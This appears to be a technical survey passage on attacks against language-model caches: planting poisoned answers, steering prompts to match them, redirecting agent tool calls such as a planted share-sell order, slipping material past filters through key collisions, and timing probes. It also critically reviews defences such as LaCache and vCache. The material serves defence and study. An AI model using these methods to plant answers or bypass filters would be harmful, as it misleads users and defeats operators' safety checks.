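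The researchers compared two versions of their attack, one that tested its prompts on the target cache and one that tested them mainly on the stand-in model. They used a simpler search method as a baseline. The table gives the share of ordinary questions that hit a planted entry.

| Cache | Tested on the target | Tested mainly on a stand-in | Simpler search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | 86.9% | 83.1% | 36.2% |
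| A cache with random-plane keys | 85.8% | 80.4% | 34.0% |
| AWS Bedrock | 80.6% | 78.2% | 12.4% |
| Azure | 88.3% | 86.7% | 15.2% |

Without an attack, none of the questions produced a false hit. The random-plane cache was the researchers' own version of SemShareKV, a design that reuses a model's intermediate calculations instead of its finished answers.

In GPTCache, the planted text showed the intended malicious behaviour for 81.1% of questions with the version tested on the target and 77.1% with the other version. These rates were lower than the hit rates, which the researchers attribute to the language model's safeguards rejecting some of the malicious prompts.

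Fifty questions is a small sample. Each question is worth two percentage points, so a single run can't produce 86.9%. The figure may be an average over repeated runs, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how many. If most of the variation is between questions, repeated runs add little information, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 75% and 94%. The difference between 86.9% and 83.1% is too small to show that one version of the attack is better.

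The choice of embedding models also favoured the attacker. The main GPTCache test used BGE as the attacker's stand-in for the cache's model, E5. When the researchers later tried every combination of four models, prompts made with one model hit a cache that used another in 49.8% to 86.9% of cases, and BGE to E5 was the most successful combination. Prompts also transferred well between MiniLM and GTE, at about 80%. When the prompts were made with a model from one of these pairs and the cache used a model from the other, the rate was only about 50% to 60%.

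When the researchers used the cache's own model, the hit rate was 92% to 94%. An attacker who knew nothing about that model and chose a poor stand-in might succeed only about half the time. Keeping the model secret therefore provides some protection, but not much, since an attacker can try several public models.

Replacing the language model behind the cache barely changed the hit rate, which stayed between 81.0% and 84.6% across five models. This makes sense because the cache compares prompts before the language model runs.

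Zhang and colleagues then tested caches that store an agent's tool calls and their results. The ordinary tasks came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of whether models choose the right tool. The attack hit GPTCache in 90.6% of cases. With the attack, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 8.7% for tool selection and from 87.0% to 3.2% for final answers.

Zhang and colleagues define tool selection under attack as the share of cases in which the agent chose the attacker's tool, which is confusing because 8.7% would then mean that the attack usually failed. The fall makes sense if the figure is instead the share of correct choices. The attack missed in 9.4% of cases, and if the agent chose correctly in about 93.2% of those, it would have been correct in 8.8% of all cases. By the same reasoning, accuracy should be 8.2%, but the reported accuracy is lower, so this reading doesn't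 fully explain the results.

All the tool tests also used the same malicious request, which asked the agent to display a file of user accounts. The tests therefore measure how often many different tasks could be redirected to that one target. Other targets might be harder to reach.

In a separate demonstration, an attacker planted a cache entry whose stored response included an order to sell 5,000 shares. Another user's question about market news falsely matched that entry, and the agent placed the order from that user's account. The demonstration shows that a stored action can run for the wrong person, but one example is not enough to estimate how often this would happen.

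### Planting in a cache full of other prompts

To test planted answers against competing cache entries, Wu, Wang and colleagues filled each cache with 1,000 other prompts and repeated each attack 500 times with randomly chosen target questions. They counted an attempt as successful if a language model judged that the returned answer had the meaning the attacker intended. This is stricter than counting cache hits, because a prompt can match a cached entry without producing the planned answer.

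The researchers wrote the crafted prompts in up to three styles. The table shows the average success rate and the range across styles and, for GPTCache, across levels of knowledge about the cache.

| Cache | Average success | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPTCache, text answers | 88% | 78–98% |
| GPTCache, generated pictures | 81% | 78–84% |
| AWS Bedrock | 81% | 76–87% |
| Azure | 89% | 85–91% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 87% | 77–93% |

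The paper's introduction gives 82% for AWS, but its three detailed AWS results average 81%. The cloud attacks used no inside knowledge of the embedding models. In GPTCache, full knowledge of the cache raised the average success rate for text from 85% to 90%, so an attacker without that knowledge could do nearly as well.

The crafted prompts also affected rewordings of the target questions. The researchers had a language model reword each of 20 target questions 20 times. When the attacker knew nothing about the cache, 95.7% of the rewordings returned the planted answer. When the attacker had full knowledge, 70.0% did, because the attacker had fitted the crafted prompt closely to the original wording. Optimising for one question can therefore make an attack less useful against a varied group of users.

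Some attempts failed because the similarity score was below the threshold, and others because a different stored prompt was closer to the target. Sometimes the crafted prompt matched an existing entry, so the cache never stored the attacker's answer. Success fell when many stored prompts closely resembled the target, but varying the total number of entries from 0 to 5,000 had little effect. A popular question may therefore be harder to poison if the cache already holds several good versions of it.

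A planted answer also disappears when its entry expires or the cache fills up. Alibaba's default lifetime for an entry is ten seconds. Wu, Wang and colleagues estimated that an attacker could keep one answer in place for a day by renewing it, at about $0.90 in total. The estimate assumes the service would not block thousands of similar requests.

The researchers ran all the cloud tests on their own installations, so the tests did not affect other customers. They reported the problem to the three providers. Alibaba confirmed the risk and agreed to add a warning to its documentation, while AWS and Azure were still investigating when the paper appeared.

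### Hidden collisions in serving software

Wu, Ying and colleagues examined the caches in several *serving frameworks*, the programs that run language models for many users. Their paper, *Cache Me, Catch You*, presented at the same conference, describes six kinds of attack on three types of cache. A semantic cache reuses answers, a *prefix cache* reuses the model's calculations for text it has already processed, and a *multimodal cache* does the same for pictures and other media.

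Their test of semantic caching imitated a customer-service system. They took 100 questions from customers who wanted to cancel a subscription, and planted answers that recommended a fictional competitor. With GPTCache's threshold at 0.8, the questions hit planted entries 66% of the time on average, and 72% with the most effective number of entries. The paper's introduction gives a rate of 75%, which its detailed results do not support. The test covered only one kind of request, so it is weak evidence of how the attack would work on a general chatbot.

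The attack became easier when the system added documents to each question. Many services search a collection for relevant passages and put them in the prompt, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. If the cache computes its key from the whole text, different questions with the same passages produce more similar keys. In the experiment, average similarity rose from about 0.77 to about 0.83, enough to take a typical pair past a threshold of 0.8. The researchers used a lower threshold of 0.6 for this test, and 100 crafted prompts achieved about as much as 500 had without the documents. The extra passages also corrected some answers, so slightly fewer hits returned the attacker's message.

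Wu, Ying and colleagues got harmful material past automated checks by using collisions between exact keys, not between embeddings. In one demonstration, a club for cat lovers used a model to reject pictures of dogs. The serving software computed each picture's key from only part of the image data, so visibly different pictures could have the same key. The researchers first submitted an unrecognisable picture, which the model accepted, and then a dog picture with the same key, which it also accepted.

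The cache had stored a processed copy of the unrecognisable picture, not the verdict "no dog", so the model still ran its check but examined that copy instead of the dog. In two similar demonstrations, a model that inspected computer code missed a malicious package because the prefix cache supplied calculations from harmless text.

These are the clearest examples of evasion in the experiments on language-model caches. In the picture test, the researchers used steering by supplying a harmless-looking cache entry and then matching it with material that the filter should have rejected. The demonstrations show that evasion is possible, but not how often it would work, because each used one prepared example.

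They also depended on errors that developers can correct in an exact cache, though not in a semantic one, by including all the relevant data in the key and using a cryptographic hash. Several projects, including vLLM, have since made changes of this kind.

### Thresholds and shared caches

The main attack results come from thresholds of 0.75 or 0.8, except in the test with added documents, which used 0.6. These settings are realistic but not universal. Zhang and colleagues give GPTCache's default as 0.7, while both conference papers give 0.8. WSO2's *Semantic Cache* recommends 0.85 to 0.94 for most uses and suggests starting at 0.85.

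A stricter threshold reduces some attacks more than others. The hit rate fell only gradually in Zhang and colleagues' tests but dropped sharply at thresholds above 0.75 in the customer-service test by Wu, Ying and colleagues. Wu, Wang and colleagues found little change until the threshold exceeded 0.95.

That last result is puzzling because the crafted prompts had an average similarity of 0.87 to the target when the attacker knew nothing about the cache, so a threshold of 0.95 should already have excluded many of them. The result is not enough to conclude that thresholds below 0.95 give no protection.

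Similarity scores also aren't comparable across embedding models. In tests by Wu, Wang and colleagues, the same styles of crafted prompt had average similarities between 0.78 and 0.90 on AWS, but between 0.89 and 0.94 on Azure. A threshold of 0.90 would stop more of these prompts on AWS than on Azure. An operator can't judge a threshold without testing it on the model that computes the scores.

Success also depends on the type of crafted prompt. *Similarity Is Not Validity*, a later paper that shares three researchers with Zhang and colleagues' original study, tested three classes of planted entry. In the class it describes as hardest, the attack succeeded from start to finish in 30.0% of cases even without the new defence. Rates above 80% are therefore possible under favourable conditions, but they do not apply to attacks on semantic caches in general.

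To plant answers for other people, an attacker must also share a cache with them. Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that services have a strong reason to share entries between users, because one person seldom asks several similar questions. But the cloud features they tested belong to individual customers' applications, so a planted answer could reach other users of the same application, not everyone who uses AWS or Azure. The experiments do not establish how many public services share cached answers between users.

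Steering does not always require a shared cache. If a service matched cached safety verdicts to prompts by meaning and kept a separate cache for each user, a user could still get a "safe" verdict on a harmless prompt and try to have it reused for a harmful one. None of these experiments measured how often that would work against an embedding cache.

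## How outsiders learn what will match, and how probing is detected

Someone who wants to cause a false hit or a false miss needs to know roughly which inputs match. Operators rarely publish this, but outsiders can infer some of it from how a filter behaves.

| What an outsider can observe | What it may indicate | What obscures it |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict | Whether this input is on the allowed or blocked side of the line | A service may run several checks and not show which one refused the input |
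| The response time | A fast reply suggests a hit | Network delays and queues |
| Repeated wording | The same answer to two different questions suggests a hit | Standard refusals are identical anyway |
| The delay before removal | Removal at upload suggests a match, while removal hours later suggests a complaint or a human review | The service may remove posts in batches |

Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker can infer hits in a language-model cache from the consistency, wording and timing of its replies.

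### Why a hit is faster

A language model has to process the whole prompt before it produces the first word of an answer. A prefix cache skips part of this work, while a semantic cache skips all of it and the generation of the answer. *InputSnatch* (2024) measured a clear difference in response time between hits and misses in GPTCache, even with network delays. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), which describes itself as the first study to reveal this timing leak in semantic caches, reported that Claude, DeepSeek and Azure OpenAI all used some form of cache sharing. *CacheProbe* (2026) uses the leak to audit whether gateways, which pass customers' requests on to model providers, keep those customers' caches separate.

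The timing difference between cache hits and misses isn't always large enough to notice. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) timed prefix caches on several models and found that the difference grew with model size and the length of the shared text. It was negligible for a model with half a billion parameters, and faster hardware reduced it. When many requests arrived each second, queueing delays hid it almost completely. A cached safety verdict should likewise be easier to notice when it replaces a call to a guard model that writes out its reasoning than when it replaces a call to a small classifier.

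Suppose hits are 100 milliseconds faster than misses on average, but random delays have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. An observer who uses the speed of a single reply to guess whether it was a hit or a miss will be wrong about 31% of the time. That measurement provides about 0.11 bits of information, where one bit is a reliable answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Averaging 16 independent measurements would reduce the error to about 2%. But sending the same request 16 times doesn't give independent measurements, because a miss normally stores an entry that the next identical request then hits.

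Most of this research is about reconstructing other people's prompts from prefix caches. It shows that timing can reveal a cache hit but doesn't measure how often anyone uses timing to get past a content filter.

### How much a yes-or-no answer reveals

An outsider who gets reliable verdicts can use them to narrow down a filter's threshold. If the outsider knows only that the threshold is between 0.70 and 0.95, testing the midpoint rules out half of the interval, and each further test can halve what remains. After ten tests, the interval is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times narrower, or about 0.00024 wide.

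This calculation assumes that an outsider can make an input with any chosen similarity to a stored entry. Without the function that computes the keys, they can't measure that similarity. They can test a series of inputs between one that matches and one that doesn't, but this finds the boundary in only one direction. An embedding of 384 numbers has 384 independent directions, so ten queries in each would total 3,840 and still give only a rough outline of the boundary.

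Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, measured how many queries such a search can take. They studied programs that altered small pictures until an image classifier mislabelled them, using only the labels the classifier returned. One program needed 14,720 queries on average and another 325,200. A classifier is different from a cache, but the figures show that a real search can need far more than the ideal ten answers.

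A cache also changes while an outsider is probing it. The outsider doesn't know which entries it holds, so a hit may come from an unrelated stored input. A miss may mean the new input was too different or the relevant entry has expired. Each miss can add an entry that affects later results. If the service limits requests per account, the cache may change faster than the outsider can map it.

### Searching on a copy of the model

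Someone who has the filter's hash function or embedding model can avoid most of these queries by computing keys on their own computer, where the operator can't see the search. A similar public model can also work, although results transfer better between some models than others. Zhang and colleagues say that testing every candidate on the real cache is slow and easy to detect, so one version of their attack relied mainly on a stand-in. Liang and colleagues assume that even their weaker attacker has access to the embedding model and the indexing method. This is sensible for testing a defence, since many services use public models.

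Monitoring queries can't detect an attacker who prepares altered pictures on another model. Chen and colleagues therefore combined their detector with a classifier trained on altered pictures. Two methods of preparing pictures on another model caused errors 59% and 74% of the time on an ordinary classifier, but only 16% and 14% of the time on the specially trained one, about the same as its error rate on unaltered pictures. However, honest users got nearly twice as many wrong labels, because the special training raised the error rate on unaltered pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%.

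### Detecting runs of near-duplicates

An outsider who has to query the filter will usually send many variations of one input. Each may look harmless, but an operator who keeps a record of recent queries can notice the series. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes such a *stateful defence* as a feature extractor, a store of earlier queries and a similarity threshold. The detector is therefore also an approximate-match system and, like the filter it protects, can produce false matches or miss real ones.

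Chen and colleagues proposed one of the first defences of this kind for image classifiers, and Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) developed a faster one, *Blacklight*.

| | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Queries compared | Those from one account | Those from all accounts |
| Key | 256 numbers from a neural network | 50 hashes of short runs of pixels |
| Rule for raising an alarm | The average distance to the 50 nearest earlier queries is below a threshold | More than 25 hashes match those of one earlier query |
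| Response | Close the account | Reject the query |
| Attack queries flagged in a comparison by Li and colleagues | Under 2% | 69% to 99.6%, depending on the attack |

Chen and colleagues counted how many alarms each attack set off before it succeeded, because every alarm would force the attacker to open a new account. The attack that took 14,720 queries triggered 288 alarms, and the one that took 325,200 triggered 6,377, or about one alarm every 51 queries in both cases. The detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and clears its history after each alarm, so it was raising alarms almost as early as it could.

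This also explains why it flagged fewer than 2% of attack queries. Li and colleagues found that 78% to 100% of attacks still succeeded against this design if the attacker continued after each alarm. *Blacklight* detected four of the five attacks they tested after two to seven queries, and the fifth after 19 to 48. When it rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

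The comparison favours *Blacklight* most if new accounts are free. If each account requires a different payment card, an attack that needs 288 accounts may be impractical even though the detector flags few of its queries. Even the best-disguised attack that Chen and colleagues tried set off 97 alarms. They calculated that avoiding every alarm would raise that attack's cost from about $20 to $1,500, at 2019 prices, if the service remembered each user's last 10,000 queries.

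Later work, including *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026), has shown that adaptive attackers, who know about such a detector, can disguise their queries well enough to evade it.

### Honest users who repeat themselves

Chen and colleagues set their threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures, and Li and colleagues reported a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. On a service that receives a million queries a day, 0.1% is 1,000 false alarms a day. Both studies estimated the rate from collections of mostly unrelated pictures, while real users often send several photographs of the same thing.

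Lee and colleagues tested this by mixing stills from fixed cameras with other harmless pictures. With its default settings, *Blacklight* wrongly flagged an average of 31% of the harmless pictures in one collection and 42% in another. (The paper defines this rate in two ways, but its results fit only the share of harmless pictures flagged.) Stricter matching removed these errors, but *Blacklight* then caught only 67% and 54% of the attack queries.

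Their own detector also tracks how the classifier's confidence changes over time. An attacker chooses each picture based on the previous result, so the confidence scores tend to follow a trend, unlike the scores for ordinary stills. The detector collects at least 15 similar queries and tests whether each score helps to predict the next. It caught nearly all the attack queries, with average false-alarm rates of 0% and 6% on the two collections.

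In that test, Lee and colleagues shuffled the camera stills, which would have removed any natural trend. They also tested 100 runs of successive stills and found no false alarms. A camera filming a slow change such as nightfall might still produce a trend that looks like an attack.

Near-duplicates are a more serious problem for a detector on a language-model cache, because the cache exists to handle them. A detector that compared everyone's questions would raise an alarm whenever a topic became popular. Comparing only the questions from one account avoids this, but someone with several accounts can divide the search between them. It may also flag an honest user who rewords a question several times after a refusal.

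Two recent designs for prefix caches track the cached text instead of the account. The design by Pennas and colleagues flags a stored prefix when different users reuse it suspiciously, and stops sharing only that prefix. They report up to 70% more cache reuse than with a separate cache for each user.

The other design, from *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026), counts how many new continuations people try after the same sensitive text. The count falls gradually with time, and emptying the cache doesn't reset it. Yan and Zhang reason that each probe reveals only a few bits, so anyone reconstructing a long secret must try many continuations. This argument is weaker for content filters, because someone who needs only one input that passes has much less to learn and may find one before the count reaches the limit.

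### Limiting what users can learn

Rate limits slow probing but don't hide the filter's answers. In 2019, according to Chen and colleagues, Google's image service allowed 1,800 queries a minute, so a search of 14,720 queries could finish in about eight minutes. With a limit of 100 queries a day, the same search would take 147 days from one account or a day and a half from 100 accounts. That limit would also make an honest user wait 50 days to process 5,000 photographs.

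*Equalised response times* hide whether a reply came from the cache. Delaying every hit until it is as slow as a miss still saves computation, but users lose the speed. Yan and Zhang delay replies only after the count for a piece of text reaches its limit. Their system chooses a delay that makes the response time look like that of a recent miss, then delays every part of the answer equally. If it held back only the first word, the following words would arrive in a burst and reveal the delay.

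They found that separating users' caches increased the typical wait for the first word by about 45% on one model under moderate load. With their method, honest users wait longer only if they need sensitive text that someone seems to be probing. But even when response times are equal, a user who receives the same paragraph in reply to two different questions can recognise a cache hit.

*Delayed enforcement* hides which input caused an alarm. Chen and colleagues estimated that if the service closes an account immediately, an attacker can learn about 5.6 bits from each account by noting which query triggered the closure. If the service waits until the account's query count reaches the next power of two, the attacker can learn at most about 4.4 bits, assuming that nobody makes more than about a million queries. But the delay gives the attacker extra queries, so a direct attack might need only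 half as many accounts.

They also suggest a shorter delay that gives the attacker at most 10% more queries. The most an attacker could learn from each account is then 6.7 bits. This is higher than the estimate for immediate closure, so the calculation doesn't show that the shorter delay reduces what an attacker learns.

A social network can slow probing by removing posts in one daily batch. Someone who adjusts each attempt after seeing the last result would then need ten days to halve the range of possible match thresholds ten times. But they could learn as much in one day by posting 1,023 evenly spaced variants together and seeing which remain, so batching works best with a limit on the number of posts. The delay also exposes other users to harmful material until the next batch. With daily batches, the copies of the Christchurch video that Facebook blocked during upload would have been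 visible for hours.

*Undisclosed models* make it harder for attackers to search for evasive inputs on an exact copy. Chen and colleagues kept their detector's neural network secret, so an attacker could learn about it only from account closures. Apple planned an undisclosed second image hash for similar reasons. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from measuring false matches, and a secret list prevents users from knowing what the filter is looking for. In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and colleagues raise this objection to scanning on phones, where users can't check whether someone has added lawful material to the list.

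The operator must also decide how to handle a query that looks like probing. Li and colleagues chose to reject it without closing the account, so an honest user flagged by mistake loses one request. They also considered returning misleading results to confuse attackers. That would be worse for honest users, who might unknowingly rely on a false answer.

Honest users want to know why a filter refused their input, but an explanation can reveal more than the refusal itself. A notice that names one of eight equally likely rules carries three bits of information. If it also gives a similarity score or identifies the matching entry, an outsider can see whether each change brings the input closer to a match. A service can instead name only the broken rule and offer a human review. Hiding the refusal altogether would prevent appeals like those against Facebook's removals of the Colombian police cartoon.

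## Hit rate against security

A cache can be very accurate for honest users and still fail against almost every attack. Because honest requests are far more common than crafted ones, an attack may barely change the figures an operator watches.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day. Of these, 40% hit the cache, and 0.5% of the hits are false, so the cache makes 2,000 wrong decisions. The next day someone adds 1,000 crafted inputs, and 80% of them hit.

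| | Ordinary day | Day with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 400,000 | 400,800 |
| False hits | 2,000 | 2,800 |
| False hits as a share of hits | 0.50% | 0.70% |
| False hits as a share of all requests | 0.20% | 0.28% |
| Attack hit rate | no attacks | 80% |

The 800 successful attacks raise the share of false hits by only 0.2 percentage points. The operator may not notice the rise, because nobody labels false hits as they happen. If staff recheck a random 1% of hits, they can expect to find about 20 false ones on an ordinary day and 28 on the day of the attack. Chance alone would produce 28 or more on about one ordinary day in 20.

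An operator therefore has to measure ordinary accuracy and the attack hit rate separately. A sample of real traffic is enough to measure accuracy, but measuring the attack hit rate requires testers who craft inputs against the operator's own cache, with the tools and knowledge a real attacker would have.

Together, the two measurements allow a comparison between the savings from a higher hit rate and the harm from additional attacks. Suppose a looser threshold raises the hit rate from 40% to 45% and the attack hit rate from 80% to 90%. If a full check costs $0.002, the 50,000 extra hits save $100 a day, but 100 more attacks succeed. The change saves money overall only if each extra attack does less than $1 of harm, even before counting extra mistakes that affect honest users. A service that answers trivia questions might accept this trade-off, but one that approves payments should not. The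 number of attacks may also rise once people learn that they work.

This calculation is for a cached allow, since loosening a blocklist's threshold makes evasion harder.

### One threshold or many

Most semantic caches use one threshold for every entry, and designers often choose it by trial. *GPT Semantic Cache* (2024) tried values from 0.60 to 0.90 in steps of 0.05 and chose 0.80, where up to 68.8% of queries hit the cache and more than 97% of the hits were correct.

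The best threshold depends on the embedding model and on the measure used to choose it. *MeanCache* chose 0.78 for the Albert model because it gave the highest F-score, which gives equal weight to making hits correct and to finding every query that could reuse an answer. At that threshold, 14% of the hits were false. A service for which a false hit is much worse than a miss should choose a stricter threshold than the one with the highest F-score.

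A single threshold also treats all stored prompts alike. In *vCache* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Schroeder, Desai and colleagues examined 45,000 classification prompts and found that correct and incorrect matches had heavily overlapping similarity scores. The best threshold varied widely between stored prompts. Their cache therefore learns a separate rule for each stored prompt, and the operator sets only δ, the largest acceptable probability of a wrong answer.

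To learn these rules, vCache sometimes runs the language model even though it has a stored answer to a similar prompt. It then records how similar the prompts were and whether the new answer agreed with the stored one. It fits an S-shaped curve to these records to estimate the probability p that the stored answer is right at a given similarity. With few records the curve is uncertain, so vCache uses a pessimistic version of it.

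Let e be the probability that vCache runs the model instead of reusing the answer. A fresh answer counts as right by definition, so

Pr[right] = e + (1 − e)p.

This is at least 1 − δ if

e ≥ 1 − δ/(1 − p).

With δ = 1%, vCache can always reuse an answer that is 99% likely to be right. At 98%, it has to run the model half the time, and at 95%, four times in five.

In tests on four sets of ordinary prompts, the largest with 150,000 web searches, vCache kept its error rate below the chosen limit. It had up to 12.5 times as many hits as caches with a fixed threshold, or up to 26 times fewer errors. On the classification prompts, however, it beat all the alternatives only when the error limit was above 1.5%.

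vCache's error limit, δ, applies to all requests, not just to cache hits, so it can permit a high error rate among the hits. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) found in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* that vCache with δ = 1% answered only 3.5% of search queries from the cache. Up to 29% of those hits could have been wrong without exceeding the limit.

In practice vCache was much more conservative. Across three collections of prompts in random order, it made only 12% to 55% of the errors it was allowed. Cui and colleagues traced much of this to a lack of records, because vCache does not reuse an entry until it has at least four comparisons for it. Between 33% and 64% of its decisions involved entries with fewer than four.

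Their own design, Surplus, lets different wordings of the same question share their records. It produced 40% more hits than vCache on those collections and stayed within the limit in all 15 tests. In a separate test on a heavily loaded server, Surplus cut the average response time by 32%, compared with 24% for vCache. Some of the caution in a per-entry rule is therefore unnecessary for meeting the limit and slows responses for honest users.

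Under these guarantees, a stored answer is "right" if it agrees with the one the model would give now, even if the model is wrong. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a cache modelled on vCache on tasks where the language model was right only 8% to 38% of the time. Between 62% and 92% of the cache's hits were wrong when compared with the true answers. A cache of safety verdicts would likewise repeat the mistakes of the full safety check, however well it matched inputs.

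### Whether the error bound survives an attacker

vCache's guarantee depends on the assumptions that prompts are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution and that the S-shaped curve correctly describes how similarity relates to correctness. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis may fail if either is false.

Even ordinary changes in traffic can break the first assumption. When Cui and colleagues sorted the classification prompts so that each category arrived in turn, vCache made 1.43 times the permitted errors in one test. Another cache, which used a single fixed threshold set on the first 10% of the prompts, made up to 18 times the permitted errors.

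An attacker can deliberately break both assumptions. Suppose a stored answer has been correct for 99% of honest prompts with a similarity of 0.90 to its entry. If δ = 1% and there are enough records to be confident of that figure, vCache will reuse the answer for any prompt at 0.90, including a crafted prompt for which the answer is always wrong. This happens because the 99% describes only honest prompts, and the curve distinguishes prompts only by similarity.

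The attack hit rate can be high even if the overall error rate stays below δ. In the invented example, δ = 1% would permit about 10,000 wrong decisions a day. The 800 successful attacks bring the total to only 2,800, well within the limit.

Planting a bad entry should be harder than steering a prompt onto a good one. A newly planted entry has no records, so vCache runs the model for the first honest user whose prompt resembles it. The model's answer disagrees with the planted one, and the cache records this against the entry. To prevent this, the attacker would first have to build up a good record for the entry by sending similar prompts that produce the same bad answer. Surplus may provide less of this protection, because it can reuse an answer from an entry with no records of its own. These are inferences from how the two caches work, since the reported tests used ordinary prompts.

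One part of Surplus, its estimate of how many wrong answers it has served, does hold up against an attacker. Surplus audits its stored answers by sending a random share φ of the requests that would have hit to the language model instead. If A of the audited answers are wrong, the cache estimates that it has served A(1 − φ)/φ wrong answers. Cui and colleagues proved that this estimate is right on average whatever the order of the requests, even if someone chooses each request after seeing earlier results, provided they can't predict which requests the cache will audit.

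With φ = 1% and 28 wrong answers found, the estimate is 28 × 99 = 2,772. That is close to the true total in the example, but it doesn't show that 800 of the errors were attacks.

### Secret keys and separate caches

*Key salting* adds the same secret text to every prompt before the cache computes its embedding. An attacker who searches for matches on another copy of the embedding model doesn't know this text, so the keys they compute are slightly wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested a random five-token string in three positions.

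| Where the secret text goes | Fall in attack hit rate, GPTCache | Fall in attack hit rate, cache with random-plane keys |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prompt | 19.2 points | 10.8 points |
| After the prompt | 9.5 points | 8.3 points |
| In a labelled field before the prompt | 21.0 points | 10.7 points |

Even with the best result, more than 60% of the attacks on GPTCache would still produce cache hits. Unlike the secret key in Naor and Yogev's Bloom filter, the salt can't scramble the keys completely, because rewordings from honest users still have to match.

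Salting needs very little computation, but Zhang and colleagues did not report how it changed the benign hit rate. It also gives less protection against someone who tests prompts on the real cache, because the test results already reflect the salt. The operator could change the salt regularly to make old results less useful, but would then have to recompute the key for every stored prompt or start with an empty cache.

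*Per-user scope* keeps planted entries away from other users but loses every hit on an entry that another user created. Zhang and colleagues did not measure this loss, which depends on how often each person repeats a question. Suppose 20 people each ask the same question twice. A shared cache runs the model once and hits 39 times, while 20 separate caches run it 20 times and hit 20 times. If each person asks only once, the shared cache hits 19 times and the separate caches never hit. The loss is therefore largest for popular questions, which give a shared cache much of its value.

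Separate caches also do nothing about steering within one account. For agents, an operator can narrow the scope further, to a single task.

### Screening prompts and checking hits

Crafted prompts often contain odd strings of words, which a filter can look for by computing their *perplexity*. A small language model reads the prompt and estimates the probability P of each word given the words before it. For a prompt of n words,

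perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P).

A perplexity of 50 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 50 equally likely words. Zhang and colleagues suggest computing a prompt's perplexity before the cache stores an entry. A prompt with very high perplexity would still get an answer, but the cache would not store the answer.

That arrangement protects only against planting entries in the cache. An attacker can also craft a prompt to match an existing entry, which doesn't require the cache to store the prompt, so the operator would also have to screen prompts at lookup. Zhang and colleagues also optimised their crafted prompts for low perplexity. They report the distribution of perplexity but not how many attacks a given perplexity limit would stop.

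Liang and colleagues measured this for a standard perplexity filter and compared it with three other checks. One computes perplexity for the prompt and its answer together. Another asks a language model whether the prompt is an attack. The third, their own design LaCache, compares the opening of a fresh answer with the opening of the stored one.

The attacks used four methods to craft a prompt. One altered an unrelated prompt until it matched the target question. The other three kept the target question and added replacement text, an order to ignore the question, or a false background passage. The table gives attack hit rates among prompts that had already made the model produce the harmful answer.

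| Check | Altered unrelated prompt | Replacement text | Order to ignore the question | False background | Benign hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Perplexity of the prompt | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Perplexity of prompt and answer | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Language-model judge | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| LaCache | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.93 |

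The perplexity filter had little effect because the attackers had selected for ordinary-looking text. It still removed 5% of the benign hits, and honest users with unusual spelling or technical vocabulary would probably lose the most. The judge did very well when the crafted prompt was about something other than the target question, but much worse when the prompt contained that question word for word and so looked like a normal request.

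Liang and colleagues credit the joint check of prompt and answer to Wu, Wang and colleagues, who found existing defences ineffective and reported an F-score of 0.87 for their own. They describe it as an improvement but not a complete solution. The weaker results in the later test were against attackers who were trying to keep perplexity low, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

A judge can also compare the new prompt with the stored one before every hit. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) argues that this adds a model call to many requests and removes much of the benefit of caching. Its system, Krites, runs the judge in the background and reuses doubtful matches only after the judge approves them.

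That saves the user a wait, but Krites still serves close matches without consulting the judge, and attackers craft prompts to look like close matches. Krites stayed within its error limit in only six of the 15 tests by Cui and colleagues, even with ordinary prompts and a judge that always agreed with the correct labels.

### LaCache

Liang and colleagues designed LaCache around the fact that an attacker can choose every word of a planted prompt but cannot control how the model would answer another user's honest question. If the planted answer differs greatly from the honest one, a short sample of the honest answer should reveal the difference.

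LaCache stores an extra key for the first 20 tokens of each answer. When a new question matches a stored one, a model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer, and the cache compares the two openings. In the main experiment, a match required a similarity of at least 0.80 between the questions and at least 0.70 between the openings. If the openings don't match, the model writes the whole answer and can often reuse the tokens it has already written.

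A theorem bounds the probability that LaCache misses an attack. Suppose the check wrongly matches two openings more than r apart with probability at most q. The theorem assumes that, for a number C between 0 and 1, the planted and honest answers are more than r/C apart, and the distance between their openings is more than C times the distance between the answers. The openings are then more than r apart, so LaCache catches the attack with probability at least 1 − q.

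The proof is simple, so the guarantee's strength depends almost entirely on its assumptions. Liang and colleagues tested those assumptions on the attack that orders the model to ignore the question. More than 95% of the pairs of openings were further apart than r. But in over half of the pairs, at least one complete answer was 20 tokens or shorter, so the check compared at least one whole answer. Among the longer answers, the openings kept 93% to 101% of the original distance on average.

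LaCache reduced the attack hit rate from 0.80 to a rounded 0.00 (about two of 475 attacks got through) for altered unrelated prompts, and from 0.95 to 0.01 for prompts containing an order to ignore the question. With other combinations of language model and embedding model, the rate for these two types of attack never exceeded 0.04.

Improving security this way lowered the benign hit rate from 1.00 to 0.93, or from 0.95 to about 0.85 with a smaller embedding model. More varied answers also produced fewer matching openings. The benign hit rate was about 0.88 when the model wrote with more randomness or when honest users asked the same question in different conversational settings.

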